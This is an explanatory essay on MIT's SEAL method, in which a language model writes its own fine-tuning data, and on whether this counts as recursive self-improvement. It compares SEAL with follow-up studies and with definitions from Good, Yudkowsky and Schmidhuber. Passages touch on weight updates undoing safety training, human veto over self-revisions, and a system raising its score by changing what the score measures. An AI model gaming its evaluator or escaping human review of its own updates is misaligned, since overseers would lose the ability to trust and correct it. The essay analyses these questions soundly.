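# Could language models that edit their own weights approach recursive self-improvement?

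## What does it mean for a language model to edit itself?

A self-editing language model writes some or all of the text used for its own further training. Ordinarily, people choose this text. A training program then uses it to adjust the numbers inside the model. The best-known example is SEAL, a method that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) released in June 2025. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "self-edit" for the text a model writes to direct its own update.

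The method drew attention because it sounds like the beginning of recursive self-improvement (RSI), a process in which a system's improvements make it better at producing its next improvements. Some readers thought SEAL was a step toward RSI. Others thought it was a useful but much less dramatic advance, a better way to teach a model the contents of a document.

### Weights, and why they normally stay fixed

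A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The function contains billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Everything the model has retained from training, from French grammar to the boiling point of water, is stored in these weights rather than in a separate file of facts.

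The weights get their values in pretraining. A program feeds the network an enormous quantity of text and, at each position, compares the network's prediction with the word that comes next. The error, or loss, is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the correct word, so the loss is close to zero for a confident correct prediction and large for a confident wrong one. The program then calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, and moves the weight slightly in that direction. This procedure is called gradient descent, and nearly every kind of training below is a variation on it.

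Suppose a newspaper reports on a new ferry line six months after a model's training ends. The model's weights contain nothing about the ferry, so if a user asks which company runs it, the model may output "I don't know" or a plausible wrong name. Supplying the answer in one conversation does not help the next user, because developers normally freeze the weights before release and conversations do not change them.

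*Memento-Skills* (2026), which proposes an external memory for AI agents, says developers freeze a model's weights because updating them continually is costly and complex. Commenters on the forum Hacker News, in archon1410's thread *Self-Adapting Language Models*, gave other reasons. New training can overwrite old knowledge (catastrophic forgetting) or undo the training that made a model behave safely, and a model that learns from all its users might leak one user's information to another. One commenter thought the real obstacle was that nobody trusts automatic tests enough to believe that an automatically trained version is better, even when its scores go up, so developers collect updates into batches and check them by hand. Forum comments are weak evidence of what companies do, but cheaper hardware would not remove this last difficulty.

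### Prompt, outside store or weights

The easiest way to give the model the ferry article is to paste it into the prompt, the text the model receives along with the question. The model uses everything in the prompt to calculate the next word, so it can copy the company's name from the article. Using information or examples from the prompt without changing the weights is called in-context learning. It works immediately, and usually well. But the prompt has a maximum length, every extra word adds computation each time, and, as MIT News' *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge* explains, the knowledge doesn't carry over to the next conversation.

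An outside store fixes the last of these problems. The article goes into a database, and a search program fetches it and pastes it into the prompt whenever a question seems related. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The store is permanent, and if the ferry changes hands, someone can update it by editing one line. However, the model still has to read the article afresh every time. *Towards In-Parameter Memory Augmentation for Large Language Models*, a survey by Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026), reports that most deployed systems supply new information as text to a frozen model in one of these ways. It also explains that text remains preferable for some purposes, because quoting exactly, tracing a claim to its source and deleting a single item are trivial in a text store but hard once training has compressed the text into weights.

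Information in the weights takes up no room in the prompt and can influence any answer, including answers for which a search program would not have fetched the article. Jyothish Pari, one of SEAL's two lead authors, gave VentureBeat the example of a coding assistant that has to internalise a company's own software framework. Pari recommended that most businesses keep changing facts in an outside database and put lasting knowledge that shapes behaviour in the weights. On that advice, the ferry article probably belongs in the database. It is still a good example for explaining the technique because it is easy to test, and researchers use similar passages for the same reason.

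How much a model gains from updating its weights as well as its prompt is an open question. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested a nine-billion-parameter model on 109 tasks in four environments, such as a single code repository or database, and let it learn from its own attempts. With no learning, it succeeded on 28.8% of tasks. Keeping records of earlier attempts in the prompt raised this to 49.4%, and updating the weights as well raised it to 51.6%, so most of the gain came from the prompt. But each environment had only 21 to 44 tasks, and a prompt that can hold a useful share of the experience from twenty tasks may be much less adequate for two thousand.

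Researchers have started to treat the choice of where a model stores what it learns as part of the learning problem. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), another survey, says that in the classical picture, learning happens in a dedicated training stage and ability resides in the parameters. It argues that neither can be taken for granted any longer. A model that edits itself still stores what it learns in its parameters, but its learning is no longer confined to a fixed training stage.

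### Getting the article into the weights

The standard tool is supervised fine-tuning, which trains a pretrained model further on a small set of chosen examples, using the same arithmetic as before. For the ferry, the examples might be the article itself, or questions about it paired with correct answers.

Adjusting every weight for one article would be wasteful, and storing a full copy of the model for each customer or topic would be worse. *LoRA* (2021), short for low-rank adaptation, describes a method that avoids both. Most of a network's weights are in large tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA freezes each original matrix *W* and trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product is added to it, so the network computes with *W* + *BA*. If *W* is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* is 4,096 by 8 and *A* is 8 by 4,096, together they hold 65,536, or 256 times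 fewer. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, the method cut the number of trainable parameters by up to 10,000 times and the memory needed by a factor of three. Its results were about as good as those of full fine-tuning on the models tested. SEAL makes its updates with LoRA, so its "edit" is a small correction added to the original weights, which stay unchanged.

Fine-tuning a model on the article does little to help it answer questions about it. Zweiger and colleagues took passages from SQuAD, a standard set of reading-comprehension questions, and tested Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, without the passages in its prompt. It answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before any training and 33.5% after fine-tuning on the relevant passage, although it could understand the passages well when they were in the prompt. They suggest that raw text may be in the wrong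 format, or too small in quantity, for a network to learn from. Training on the ferry article makes its exact sentences more probable, but doesn't necessarily enable the model to answer a question about the same fact framed differently.

Synthetic data, meaning training text that a model wrote, can help here. With the ferry article in its prompt, the model can list what follows from it, such as that a named company operates boats between the two ports, that travellers had no direct crossing before the opening date, and that the earlier service closed for a particular reason. Each fact then appears in several forms, and the model fine-tunes on the list. In effect, the method uses what the model can do with the article in its prompt to prepare it for working without the article. The MIT group compares this to a student who rewrites a lecture as notes before an exam.

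Some notes are better than others, but it is hard to tell which beforehand. Reinforcement learning suits this situation because it doesn't require someone to supply the right output, as supervised fine-tuning does. Instead, the model produces attempts, something scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. For the ferry, the model would write several sets of notes, a separate copy of the model would train on each set, and every copy would then take a quiz without the article. The model would then be trained to write notes like those that led to the best quiz result. SEAL does this over many passages, and in the SQuAD test it brought accuracy to 47.0%.

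A self-editing model in this sense controls what it studies and sometimes how, while people and the programs they wrote handle the rest. The model writes text, and an ordinary program carries out the gradient descent that changes the weights. The model never inspects its weights or picks out a number to change. People also supplied the passages, the quiz questions and the correct answers. In a second experiment, on visual puzzles, the self-edits also specified training settings such as the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights), but the model chose from tools the researchers had prepared.

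### The reception in June 2025

Days before SEAL appeared, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, published *The Gentle Singularity*, a blog post about scientists using AI to speed up AI research. He called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", but conceded that it was not the same as an AI system updating its own code with no human involved. Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, a column for *Fortune*, replied that new research supported Altman. Kahn cited the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that repeatedly rewrites its own program and keeps the versions that work. Over 80 generations, its score on a common coding benchmark rose from 20% to 50%.

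The Darwin Gödel Machine edits the software around a language model, and its gains persisted when the researchers swapped in another model. SEAL instead edits only a model's weights. Huang and colleagues observed in October 2026 that most recursive self-improvement still takes place outside the model, in prompts, tools and stored skills, and they listed self-improvement within the weights as an open research direction.

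Press coverage tended to blur these distinctions. SEAL went online on June 12, and Synced's *MIT Researchers Unveil "SEAL"* presented it as a new step towards self-improving AI, alongside Altman's post and a disputed rumour that OpenAI was already running recursively self-improving AI internally. Notebookcheck wrongly reported that models could now update their knowledge in real time without relying on external datasets. Testing a single self-edit took 30 to 45 seconds, and the passages and questions came from an external dataset. The Decoder's *Researchers say they may have found a ladder* took a narrower view, presenting SEAL as a possible way past the "data wall", the point at which developers run out of human-written text to train on. The MIT group makes a similar argument, citing a projection that developers will reach the wall by 2028.

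Readers who discussed the paper online were also split. One thought the implications were massive, provided large labs could scale the method up. Another replied that the method was closer to self-refinement than to self-improvement. This reader compared it to writing out a book's key points and studying them, which helps a person remember the book better but not discover anything that isn't in it. On Hacker News, a commenter in archon1410's thread who had looked at the code saw a LoRA adapter merged into the original model and asked what was new.

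The comparison with notes on a book is a serious objection, not least because the SEAL paper uses nearly the same comparison to explain its method. But SEAL trains the note-taking as well as the memory, and a system that gets better at preparing its own training material has improved a skill that affects its later improvement. In June 2025, neither side had evidence about whether that gain could compound.

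The lead authors' statements give some support to both readings. In an Arize interview, *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Pari described a modest motive. A great deal of information flows through a model and then disappears, and the group wanted to know whether the model could retain it. Pari also told MIT News of wanting a model "that can keep improving itself". In the same article, Adam Zweiger, the other lead author, called the inability to update a key barrier to language models doing meaningful science, and said that fully deployed self-adapting models were "still far off". When a second wave of enthusiasm in October 2025 brought announcements of "the end of the frozen-weights era", Pari told VentureBeat that SEAL was early work and needed much more testing.

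SEAL clearly does data ingestion, moving information from a given source into a model's weights so that the model can use it without the source. The disagreement is about what separates this from recursive self-improvement, and what researchers would have to solve before a model that can absorb an article could also keep raising its own capacity to improve.

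## How does the self-editing loop work, and what did it achieve?

SEAL runs one training loop inside another. The inner loop trains a copy of the model on one self-edit and tests the result. The outer loop uses reinforcement learning to improve how the model writes self-edits.

### One round, step by step

Each training example in SEAL is a pair. The context, *C*, is the material the model should learn from, and the task, *τ*, is the test of whether it has learned it. In the ferry example, *C* is the newspaper article and *τ* is a set of questions with their correct answers. If θ stands for the model's current weights, a round goes like this:

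1. The model receives *C*, along with a fixed instruction from the researchers, and writes a self-edit, SE. It doesn't see the questions.
2. A program copies the model and fine-tunes the copy on the self-edit. In symbols, θ′ = SFT(θ, SE), where SFT is supervised fine-tuning and θ′ stands for the copy's new weights.
3. The copy answers the questions in *τ* without the article in its prompt.
4. A grader marks the answers. The self-edit earns a reward of 1 if training on it improved the result, and 0 if it did not.
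5. Once the program has done this for several self-edits on each of many contexts, it updates the original weights θ so that the rewarded self-edits become more probable.

The last step starts from θ and not from θ′. Every copy that trained on a trial self-edit goes in the bin, along with whatever it learned about ferries. A model that has been through SEAL's training on a hundred articles comes out with a better way of writing notes, and it still needs a fresh inner update before it can answer questions about any particular article. (Some facts may seep in anyway, because the outer update trains on the text of the successful notes, but this is a side effect.)

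Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, rebuilt SEAL around a newer model and describe the same cloning procedure. They also point out that the inner update is designed to improve answers about one passage, not to make the model better at absorbing the next one. Any improvement in the ability to improve has to come from the outer loop.

After the outer training, the model reads a new document and writes a self-edit. A program fine-tunes the model on the self-edit and this time keeps the updated weights, θ′. This doesn't require a quiz.

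### What the outer loop optimises

Zweiger and colleagues train the model to minimise this quantity:

*L*(θ) = −E₍*C*,*τ*₎ [ E_SE [ *r*(SE, *τ*, θ) ] ]

The aim is to find weights that make the model's self-edits succeed as often as possible. E means an average. The inner average is over the self-edits that a model with weights θ would write for context *C*, and the outer one is over the pairs of contexts and tasks in the training set. The reward *r* is 1 or 0, as above. The formula has a minus sign because training programs conventionally minimise a quantity.

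The weights θ enter this formula in two places. They determine which self-edits the model writes, which is normal in reinforcement learning, but they also appear inside the reward, which is unusual. The answer "408" to a maths question is right or wrong regardless of which model wrote it, whereas the value of a self-edit depends on which model will be trained on it. For example, a note that mentions the ferry company but leaves out its port might be enough for a model that already associates the two, and useless to one that doesn't.

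Training changes θ, so a reward measured in an earlier round describes how well a self-edit worked on an earlier version of the model. In reinforcement learning terms, the weights are part of the state, even though the model cannot read them. The program therefore can't build up a large log of self-edits and scores and keep learning from it. In each round, the current model has to write new self-edits, and the program has to test them on copies of that model.

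Two standard algorithms satisfy this requirement. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) raises the probability of outputs that scored better than expected and limits how much one update can change the model. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is similar but compares each output's score with the average score of a group of outputs for the same prompt. Zweiger and colleagues tried both and found the training unstable. Noise in the reward may have contributed, since the same self-edit can produce different test scores on different training runs.

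The researchers switched to a cruder method called ReST-EM, which is rejection sampling followed by fine-tuning. The model writes several self-edits, the program discards the ones that fail, and the model trains on the rest as if they were correct answers supplied by a person. "EM" stands for expectation-maximisation, an old statistical technique that alternates between two steps. Here the first step is sampling and grading, and the second is fine-tuning.

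The method is cruder, but it does follow from the objective. Take *N* contexts with *M* self-edits each, and treat each measured reward *r*ᵢⱼ as a plain number. The gradient of *L* is then approximately

−(1/*NM*) Σᵢ Σⱼ *r*ᵢⱼ ∇ log *p*_θ(SEᵢⱼ | *C*ᵢ)

where *p*_θ(SEᵢⱼ | *C*ᵢ) is the probability that the model gives to self-edit *j* for context *i*. Every term with a reward of 0 disappears. What remains is the gradient of ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the self-edits that worked.

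A change in θ could also make a self-edit more effective by helping the model learn more from the same notes. The formula omits this effect because it treats rewards as plain numbers, with no term for how they vary with θ. Computing that term would require differentiating through the whole inner fine-tuning run and then through a right-or-wrong score, which has no useful gradient. SEAL's outer loop therefore trains the model to write better notes, and any change in how well it learns from them is a side effect.

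### Learning passages from Wikipedia

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B and SQuAD, a set of questions written by crowdworkers about Wikipedia passages. The model was told to read the passage and "produce a list of implications derived directly or indirectly from the content". Each line of the list became a separate training text, and the copy trained on them ten times using LoRA. GPT-4.1, a much larger OpenAI model, graded the copy's answers against the reference answers.

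Training took two rounds. In each round, the model wrote five self-edits for each of 50 passages. The program tested every self-edit three times with different random seeds, averaged the scores, and kept the best self-edit for each passage. This differs slightly from the reward in the formula, because a passage still contributed one example even if all five attempts did badly. The model then trained twice on the 50 selected self-edits, in batches of ten, which took about ten steps of gradient descent. The entire effect of the reinforcement learning therefore came from a hundred examples and about twenty steps over the two rounds.

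The researchers ran the final test in two ways, using 200 passages and 974 questions from a separate part of SQuAD. In the single-passage test, the model learned one passage, answered about five questions on it, and returned to its earlier weights before the next passage. In the many-passage test, the model wrote five self-edits for every passage, trained on all of them at once, and then answered all the questions.

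The June 2025 paper and its September revision give different sets of many-passage results. *Knowledge is Not Enough* (Tang, Wang and Zhang, 2026) reprints the revised figures, which come from updating all of the model's weights and include a larger test on 2,067 passages. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly without the passages in the prompt.

| What the model trained on | One passage | 200 passages (June 2025) | 200 passages (revised) | 2,067 passages (revised) |
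|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7 | 32.7 | 32.7 | 29.0 |
| The passages alone | 33.5 | 32.2 | 36.0 | 31.2 |
| Passages and untrained self-edits | 39.7 | 41.0 | 50.6 | 43.4 |
| Passages and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 | 59.4 | 49.2 |
| Passages and SEAL's self-edits | 47.0 | 43.8 | 58.2 | 46.4 |

In the single-passage column, slightly less than half of the gain came from making notes at all. Untrained self-edits added 6.2 percentage points to the model's score from the bare passage, and reinforcement learning added another 7.3. A post on X, quoted in VentureBeat's *Self-improving language models are becoming reality with MIT's updated SEAL*, called the combined gain a 40% boost in factual recall. That is correct as a ratio, since 47.0 is 1.4 times 33.5, but it may give the wrong idea of how much the model remembered, because the model still got more than half of the questions wrong.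 *SPA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same model answers 91.4% correctly with the passages in its prompt.

The result that attracted the most attention was that a model with seven billion parameters wrote better study notes than GPT-4.1, though its lead in the single-passage test was only 0.7 points, or about seven questions out of 974, which is too small to mean much. Matching GPT-4.1 is still impressive, but only the small model had been trained for the task. GPT-4.1 received the same plain instruction, with no feedback on which notes helped Qwen. The instruction also matters a great deal, since asking the untrained small model for a "long list" of implications was enough to reach 49.3%.

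With 200 passages, SEAL led GPT-4.1 by 4.4 points in the June version of the paper but trails it by 1.2 points in the revised version. The revised figures are more reliable because the baselines are much stronger. In the June version, training on GPT-4.1's notes did worse than training on notes from Qwen before its SEAL training, which suggests a problem with the training setup. With 2,067 passages, SEAL trails GPT-4.1 by 2.8 points, and its lead over untrained self-edits shrinks from 7.6 points to 3.0.

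So reinforcement learning improves a model's self-edits in every column, but SEAL doesn't always beat GPT-4.1. Jyothish Pari told VentureBeat that larger models wrote more useful self-edits, citing an experiment in the revised paper, and compared this to students improving their study techniques.

### Better notes, or a better student?

SEAL's gains came from training the model's note-taking, which may not have been the right thing to train. Tang, Wang and Zhang of Peking University instead tried to make the model better at using what it had absorbed. They kept the untrained self-edits, which give 39.7% in the single-passage test.

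PaST first fine-tunes a model on some practice passages, giving weights θ_sft. It then applies reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers from memory, giving weights θ_rl. The difference, *v* = θ_rl − θ_sft, is a list of numbers called a skill vector. To teach a model new passages, PaST fine-tunes it on them in the usual way and adds *v* to the resulting weights. The researchers argue that this works because learning facts and learning to use them change the weights in nearly perpendicular directions, so adding one change does little damage to the other.

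The single-passage score rose from 39.7% to 56.9%, almost ten points above SEAL, on the same training passages and with unoptimised notes. Tang and colleagues suggest that note quality may not be the bottleneck. I think of this as adding the term missing from SEAL's gradient.

 

PaST uses reinforcement learning to train the student directly, while SEAL uses it to train the model that writes the notes. Some of PaST's gain may come from practising the question format, since the practice and test questions have the same form. Its advantage also nearly vanishes with more material. On 200 passages, PaST scores 58.7% and SEAL 58.2%, and on 2,067 passages PaST scores 49.2%.

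A group at Tsinghua University tested what happens if the model just writes far more notes. Their method, SPA, uses no reinforcement learning. It cycles through seven fixed instructions, which ask for things like key concepts, case studies, a discussion between two readers, or an explanation in the style of a teacher. SEAL does better than SPA with only a few notes per passage, but at 27 notes per passage SPA is already ahead, and its lead grows with more notes.

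At the largest scale, the group generated about 3,200 notes per passage, or 120 million tokens in total, 4,000 times the length of the original text. SEAL reached 74.2% and SPA reached 91.3%, almost the same as the model scores with the passages in its prompt. Even simply asking the model to rephrase each passage (86.9%) or to write questions and answers about it (89.6%) beat SEAL.

Tang and colleagues attribute the problem to repetition. When they compressed SEAL's notes on five articles, the text shrank about 19-fold, compared with about 4-fold for SPA's. Text shrinks more when it repeats the same phrases and patterns. The outer loop rewards an effective style of note, so the model produces more and more notes in that style, and the three-thousandth adds very little.

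SEAL's reinforcement learning is probably to blame here, rather than its use of a single instruction. When the group used only SPA's own "implications" instruction, with no reinforcement learning and less than a fifth as much text, the model scored 85.5%. The wording differs from SEAL's, so the comparison isn't exact, but wording alone is unlikely to explain an eleven-point gap. However, the MIT group trained its model to write one good self-edit at a time, never thousands. SEAL gets more out of each page of notes, which is useful when training text is expensive but much less so when a model can produce it cheaply in bulk.

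### Choosing the settings for visual puzzles

In the SQuAD experiment, the researchers fixed the training settings and the model wrote the data. Their other experiment reversed this, using the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after a transformation, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

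The model was Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta with no special training on ARC. Earlier researchers had shown that such models do much better with test-time training, in which a program briefly fine-tunes the model on altered versions of a puzzle's examples before the model answers. In SEAL, the model itself chooses which alterations to use and how to train on them.

The self-edit here is a short form that the model fills in. Four switches each turn a ready-made tool for altering the examples on or off. The model also chooses whether to compute the loss on all of the text or only on the answer grids, and it sets the learning rate and the number of passes over the data. It writes no training examples of its own, and the switches and the choice of loss allow only 32 combinations.

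For each of 11 training puzzles, the model filled in the form 15 times, and the program kept the forms that led to a correct answer and did not take too many training steps. The researchers then tested the model on eight other puzzles, with five attempts at each:

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt, no weight updates | 0% |
| Self-edits without reinforcement learning | 20% |
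| SEAL | 72.5% |
| Settings made by people | 100% |

With 40 attempts, 72.5% is 29 successes and 20% is eight. The improvement is large, but the attempts are not independent, because they come from only eight puzzles. The researchers also picked puzzles that this model could solve with well-chosen test-time training, which explains the 100%. The 72.5% therefore measures how often the model found workable settings when they were known to exist, not how much of ARC the method could solve.

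The human-made settings were also the same for every puzzle, so a model could have scored 100% by choosing those settings every time, without looking at the grids. Zweiger and colleagues more or less acknowledge this when they explain why 11 training puzzles were enough "for learning a fixed self-edit". The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can steer a model away from bad training settings and towards good ones, but it couldn't have shown whether the model can fit the settings to the problem.

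### Letting the model write the instructions

In both experiments, people designed the template that the model filled in, either a request for implications or a form with switches. Cheong and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University had the model write the template itself for the SQuAD task. Their model, Qwen3-8B, wrote instructions for producing study notes, along with the training settings, and then followed them. In each round, it proposed five templates and completed each one three times for every passage. They chose a newer model that reasons before it answers because earlier Qwen models often failed to produce anything usable.

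Working from its weights alone, the model did about as well as it did with SEAL's standard "implications" instruction. A second variant gave the model an archive of the two best and two worst templates so far, with their scores. This variant beat the "implications" instruction and peaked at 45.1%, below the 50.3% the model reached with the best human-written instruction, which just asks it to rewrite the passage in a few different ways.

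In both variants, the templates soon became alike. The archive helped briefly, but it also gave the model examples to imitate, which could speed up the loss of variety. Cheong and colleagues conclude that such a system probably needs an explicit reward for novelty. They tested only one adaptation step on one kind of task, so the results are not conclusive. But they found the same narrowing in strategies that the Tsinghua group found in the notes themselves, and in both cases a simple human instruction did better.

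### What the loop costs

In most reinforcement learning for language models, calculating a reward takes little compute. A program compares the final answer with the correct one, or another model reads the output once and scores it. In SEAL, each reward requires a complete fine-tuning run followed by a test, so evaluating each self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds.

A round on SQuAD uses 50 passages, with five self-edits per passage and three runs per self-edit, for a total of 750 inner loops. Each round took about six hours on two H100s, Nvidia processors common in data centres. The ARC training took two to three hours on a single processor. A university group could easily do this much computing, but on SQuAD it produced only a hundred training examples. At the same speed, a million inner loops would take the two processors about eleven months, and each loop would take longer with a larger model.

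Much of this computation is needed only during the outer training. After that, absorbing a document takes one self-edit and one fine-tuning run. Even so, Pari told VentureBeat that updating weights while a model is in use would require new systems infrastructure. Also, when the MIT group applied several updates in a row, the model gradually lost what it had learned from the earlier ones.

The outer loop also needs a test for every context, which may limit it more than the computing requirements do. Most documents, unlike SQuAD's passages, come without questions and answers. Pari thinks SEAL can train on anything with a computable reward. For ordinary text, the paper proposes that the model write questions while the document is in its prompt, then use them to grade the copy that must answer without the document.

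## What separates better data ingestion from recursive self-improvement?

SEAL's outer loop made a model better at writing notes for its own fine-tuning. Whether that counts as recursive self-improvement depends a good deal on the definition, because researchers have applied the term to several things and disagree about what it requires.

### From the intelligence explosion to seed AI

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones again, and this would lead to what Good called an "intelligence explosion". Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quotes the passage and asks what the "self" in the modern phrase refers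 to. The question is fair, because Good's machine builds a successor rather than changing itself.

The argument works only if a gain in intelligence brings a comparable gain in the ability to design. The philosopher David Chalmers named this the proportionality thesis (Yampolskiy, 2015, *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*). If every generation is 10% better at design than its parent, the tenth is about 2.6 times as good as the original. But if the first gain is 10% and each later gain is half the one before, the total gain never passes about 21%.

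Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that makes other programs run faster. When someone runs it on its own source code, it becomes perhaps 20% faster. A second run gains another 3%, and after a few more the gains reach zero. The program literally improves itself, and each improved version makes the next improvement, but this doesn't lead to runaway growth in its abilities.

Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised the term recursive self-improvement. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes Yudkowsky's "seed AI" as an initial system whose self-improvements expand its capacity to improve, not just its performance on tasks. Yudkowsky used the term "non-recursive optimization" for cases where one part of a system optimises another. Most machine learning fits this description, because the training program improves the network but the network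 doesn't improve the training program.

### The Gödel machine

The most exact account of a system that can improve its own improver is a theoretical design. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program with two parts. One part deals with the outside world, for example by steering a robot. The other part, the proof searcher, looks for mathematical proofs about the program itself. The designer supplies axioms that describe the hardware, the program's initial code, whatever people know about the environment, and a utility function, which is a formula for success. A typical choice is the expected sum of future rewards:

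*u*(*s*, *Env*) = E [ Σ *r*(τ) ]

Here *s* is the state of the machine, *Env* is the state of its environment, and *r*(τ) is the reward it receives at time τ. The sum runs from the present to the end of the machine's life.

The searcher generates pairs of candidate rewrites and proofs. It looks for a proof that running the rewrite now gives higher utility than leaving the code alone and continuing to search. When it finds one, the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher. The comparison also prevents the machine from accepting a small gain too early, since continuing to search covers every better rewrite that the search might find later.

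A Gödel machine avoids an infinite regress in which every improver needs an improver of its own. The utility of a rewrite includes its effects on all later rewrites, so a single proof covers every level at once. The proofs can also be limited in scope. To justify doubling the speed of one subroutine in its proof searcher, the machine only has to prove that the change will save more time than it takes to make, not calculate its exact future rewards.

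The machine may even replace its utility function, provided that the new one is better by the standard of the old. But the freedom to rewrite everything doesn't guarantee growing intelligence. If repeating one simple action forever earns the most reward, the best rewrite could delete the proof searcher and make the machine less intelligent.

A Gödel machine can adopt only changes that it can prove are useful, which is probably why nobody has built one that does much. Nobody knows how to prove that a given set of study notes will improve a neural network. Zhang and colleagues observe that practical systems rely on statistical tests instead of such guarantees. The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025, for instance, takes its name from Schmidhuber's Gödel machine but evaluates its rewrites by their benchmark scores.

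### Three levels, and a line drawn in 2026

Yampolskiy divides self-changing software into three levels. Self-modification alters the code without improving it, as when a computer virus rewrites itself to escape detection. Weak self-improvement tunes a program without changing its basic algorithm, and soon yields diminishing returns. Strong, or recursive, self-improvement requires that a system "gets better at getting better", so that each version is better than the last at producing its successor.

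Adding hardware doesn't count as recursive self-improvement. A system that buys more memory runs better but doesn't get better at improving itself, whereas one that engineers a faster type of memory might. In 2015, Yampolskiy knew of no working example of recursive self-improvement. In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues still placed virtually all language models and agents on the middle level.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) reviews 1,250 papers and separates bounded self-refinement from open-ended recursive self-improvement. Bounded self-refinement improves a system against a fixed external evaluator, and the process eventually settles. Open-ended recursive self-improvement also changes the criteria or machinery used to improve the system, with no fixed external reference point. Nearly all of the papers studied the bounded kind.

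Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, give the most useful formal definition. They divide a learning system into three parts. The policy, *h*, is how the system performs its tasks. The inductive bias, *B*, is how the policy learns, and includes the rules for choosing training data and the optimisation method. The bias update function, *U*, is whatever revises *B*. Slightly simplified, one cycle is:

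*h*ₜ₊₁ = *A*(*B*ₜ, *h*ₜ, *E*ₜ₊₁)

(*B*ₜ₊₁, *U*ₜ₊₁) = *U*ₜ(*B*ₜ, *h*ₜ₊₁, *F*ₜ₊₁)

*A* is the learning process, *E* is new experience, and *F* is feedback on earlier attempts. *U*, the procedure for revising how the system learns, appears on both sides of the second line, so it also produces its own successor.

Their example is a coding agent that keeps submitting patches without testing them. If the agent adds an instruction to run the tests first, it has changed *h*. If it changes the rule for selecting which past attempts to train on, it has changed *B*. If it replaces the procedure that generates such rules and uses the new one in later cycles, it has changed *U*. Only a system that can change *U* meets their definition of RSI.

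*From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a much less demanding definition, under which a system performs RSI when it modifies itself, keeps the changes, and uses the updated system for later tasks and further modifications. SEAL is one of its examples. The paper also writes each round with an update procedure *U*, but this *U* has no time subscript and stays the same from round to round. The paper notes that a changed model can still produce different candidates within that procedure. The two surveys, published in the same month, therefore disagree about whether a system with a fixed update procedure can count as RSI, so whether SEAL qualifies depends on which definition a writer is using.

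### How much may people still do?

I. J. Good gave people no part in the process once the first ultraintelligent machine existed. Schmidhuber wanted to eliminate the need for human effort but still relied on a designer to write the axioms and the utility function. Yampolskiy called a team of humans and AI systems "indirect" RSI, but hesitated because the scientists in such a team don't themselves improve. Zhang and colleagues' definition doesn't require the absence of people, although their main thesis concerns systems that improve themselves without human intervention. Chen and colleagues place open-ended RSI in closed loops, where no person reviews the changes, while Pu and colleagues allow human approval in the process.

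Whether a system is improving itself depends partly on what people do in the loop. People who only approve or reject finished revisions may slow the loop down, but each version can still be better than the last at producing the next one. If people invent the revisions, they are a large part of the improver, and their contribution doesn't count as self-improvement by the system. Veto power matters enormously for safety but has little bearing on whether improvements compound.

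A similar difficulty is whether the evaluator can stay fixed. Under Chen and colleagues' definition, a system with a fixed outside evaluator isn't doing open-ended RSI. Yet the recursive coding agent in Pu and colleagues' example keeps its task objective and acceptance criteria, and a Gödel machine judges any change of goal by its original goal. Allowing a fixed evaluator seems better because, as Pu and colleagues warn, a system without one may raise its score only by changing what the score measures. However, a fixed evaluator also limits what the system can get better at. For example, once a model answers every reading-comprehension question correctly, a reward based on those questions can't improve it further.

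### Four tests for SEAL

These definitions overlap enough to give four practical tests. Each test needs a separate answer for each of SEAL's two loops, because much of the confusion about the method comes from crediting one loop with what the other does.

| Test | Inner loop (learning a document) | Outer loop (learning to write self-edits) |
|---|---|---|
| Does the change persist? | Only after deployment, and later edits erode it | Yes |
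| Does it alter the improver, or only the stock of knowledge? | Knowledge | One part of the improver |
| Who sets the goal, the evaluator and the update rule? | People | People |
| Does the improved system produce larger later improvements with equal resources? | No sign of it | For the next document, probably; for the next outer round, no sign of it |

**Persistence** is the easiest condition to satisfy. A process has to keep its results to build on them, but keeping them is not enough for recursive self-improvement, because even a saved text file meets this condition.

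**The improver** includes everything that produces the next improvement: the model, the training procedure, the evaluator and the people who run them. SEAL's inner loop adds knowledge to the model, while its outer loop changes how the model prepares material to learn from. In Pu and colleagues' terms, the model's answers to questions belong to *h* and its note-writing to *B*, although the same weights produce both. The reinforcement learning that trains the note-writing corresponds to *U*, and SEAL does not revise it.

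**Control** lies almost entirely with people. In the reading experiment, Zweiger and colleagues fixed the passages, questions, answer key, prompt, optimiser, reward and number of rounds. They also selected the training settings from a grid of 200 combinations. In the puzzle experiment, the model chose some settings, but the researchers supplied the tools and discarded any configuration that needed more than 375 training steps.

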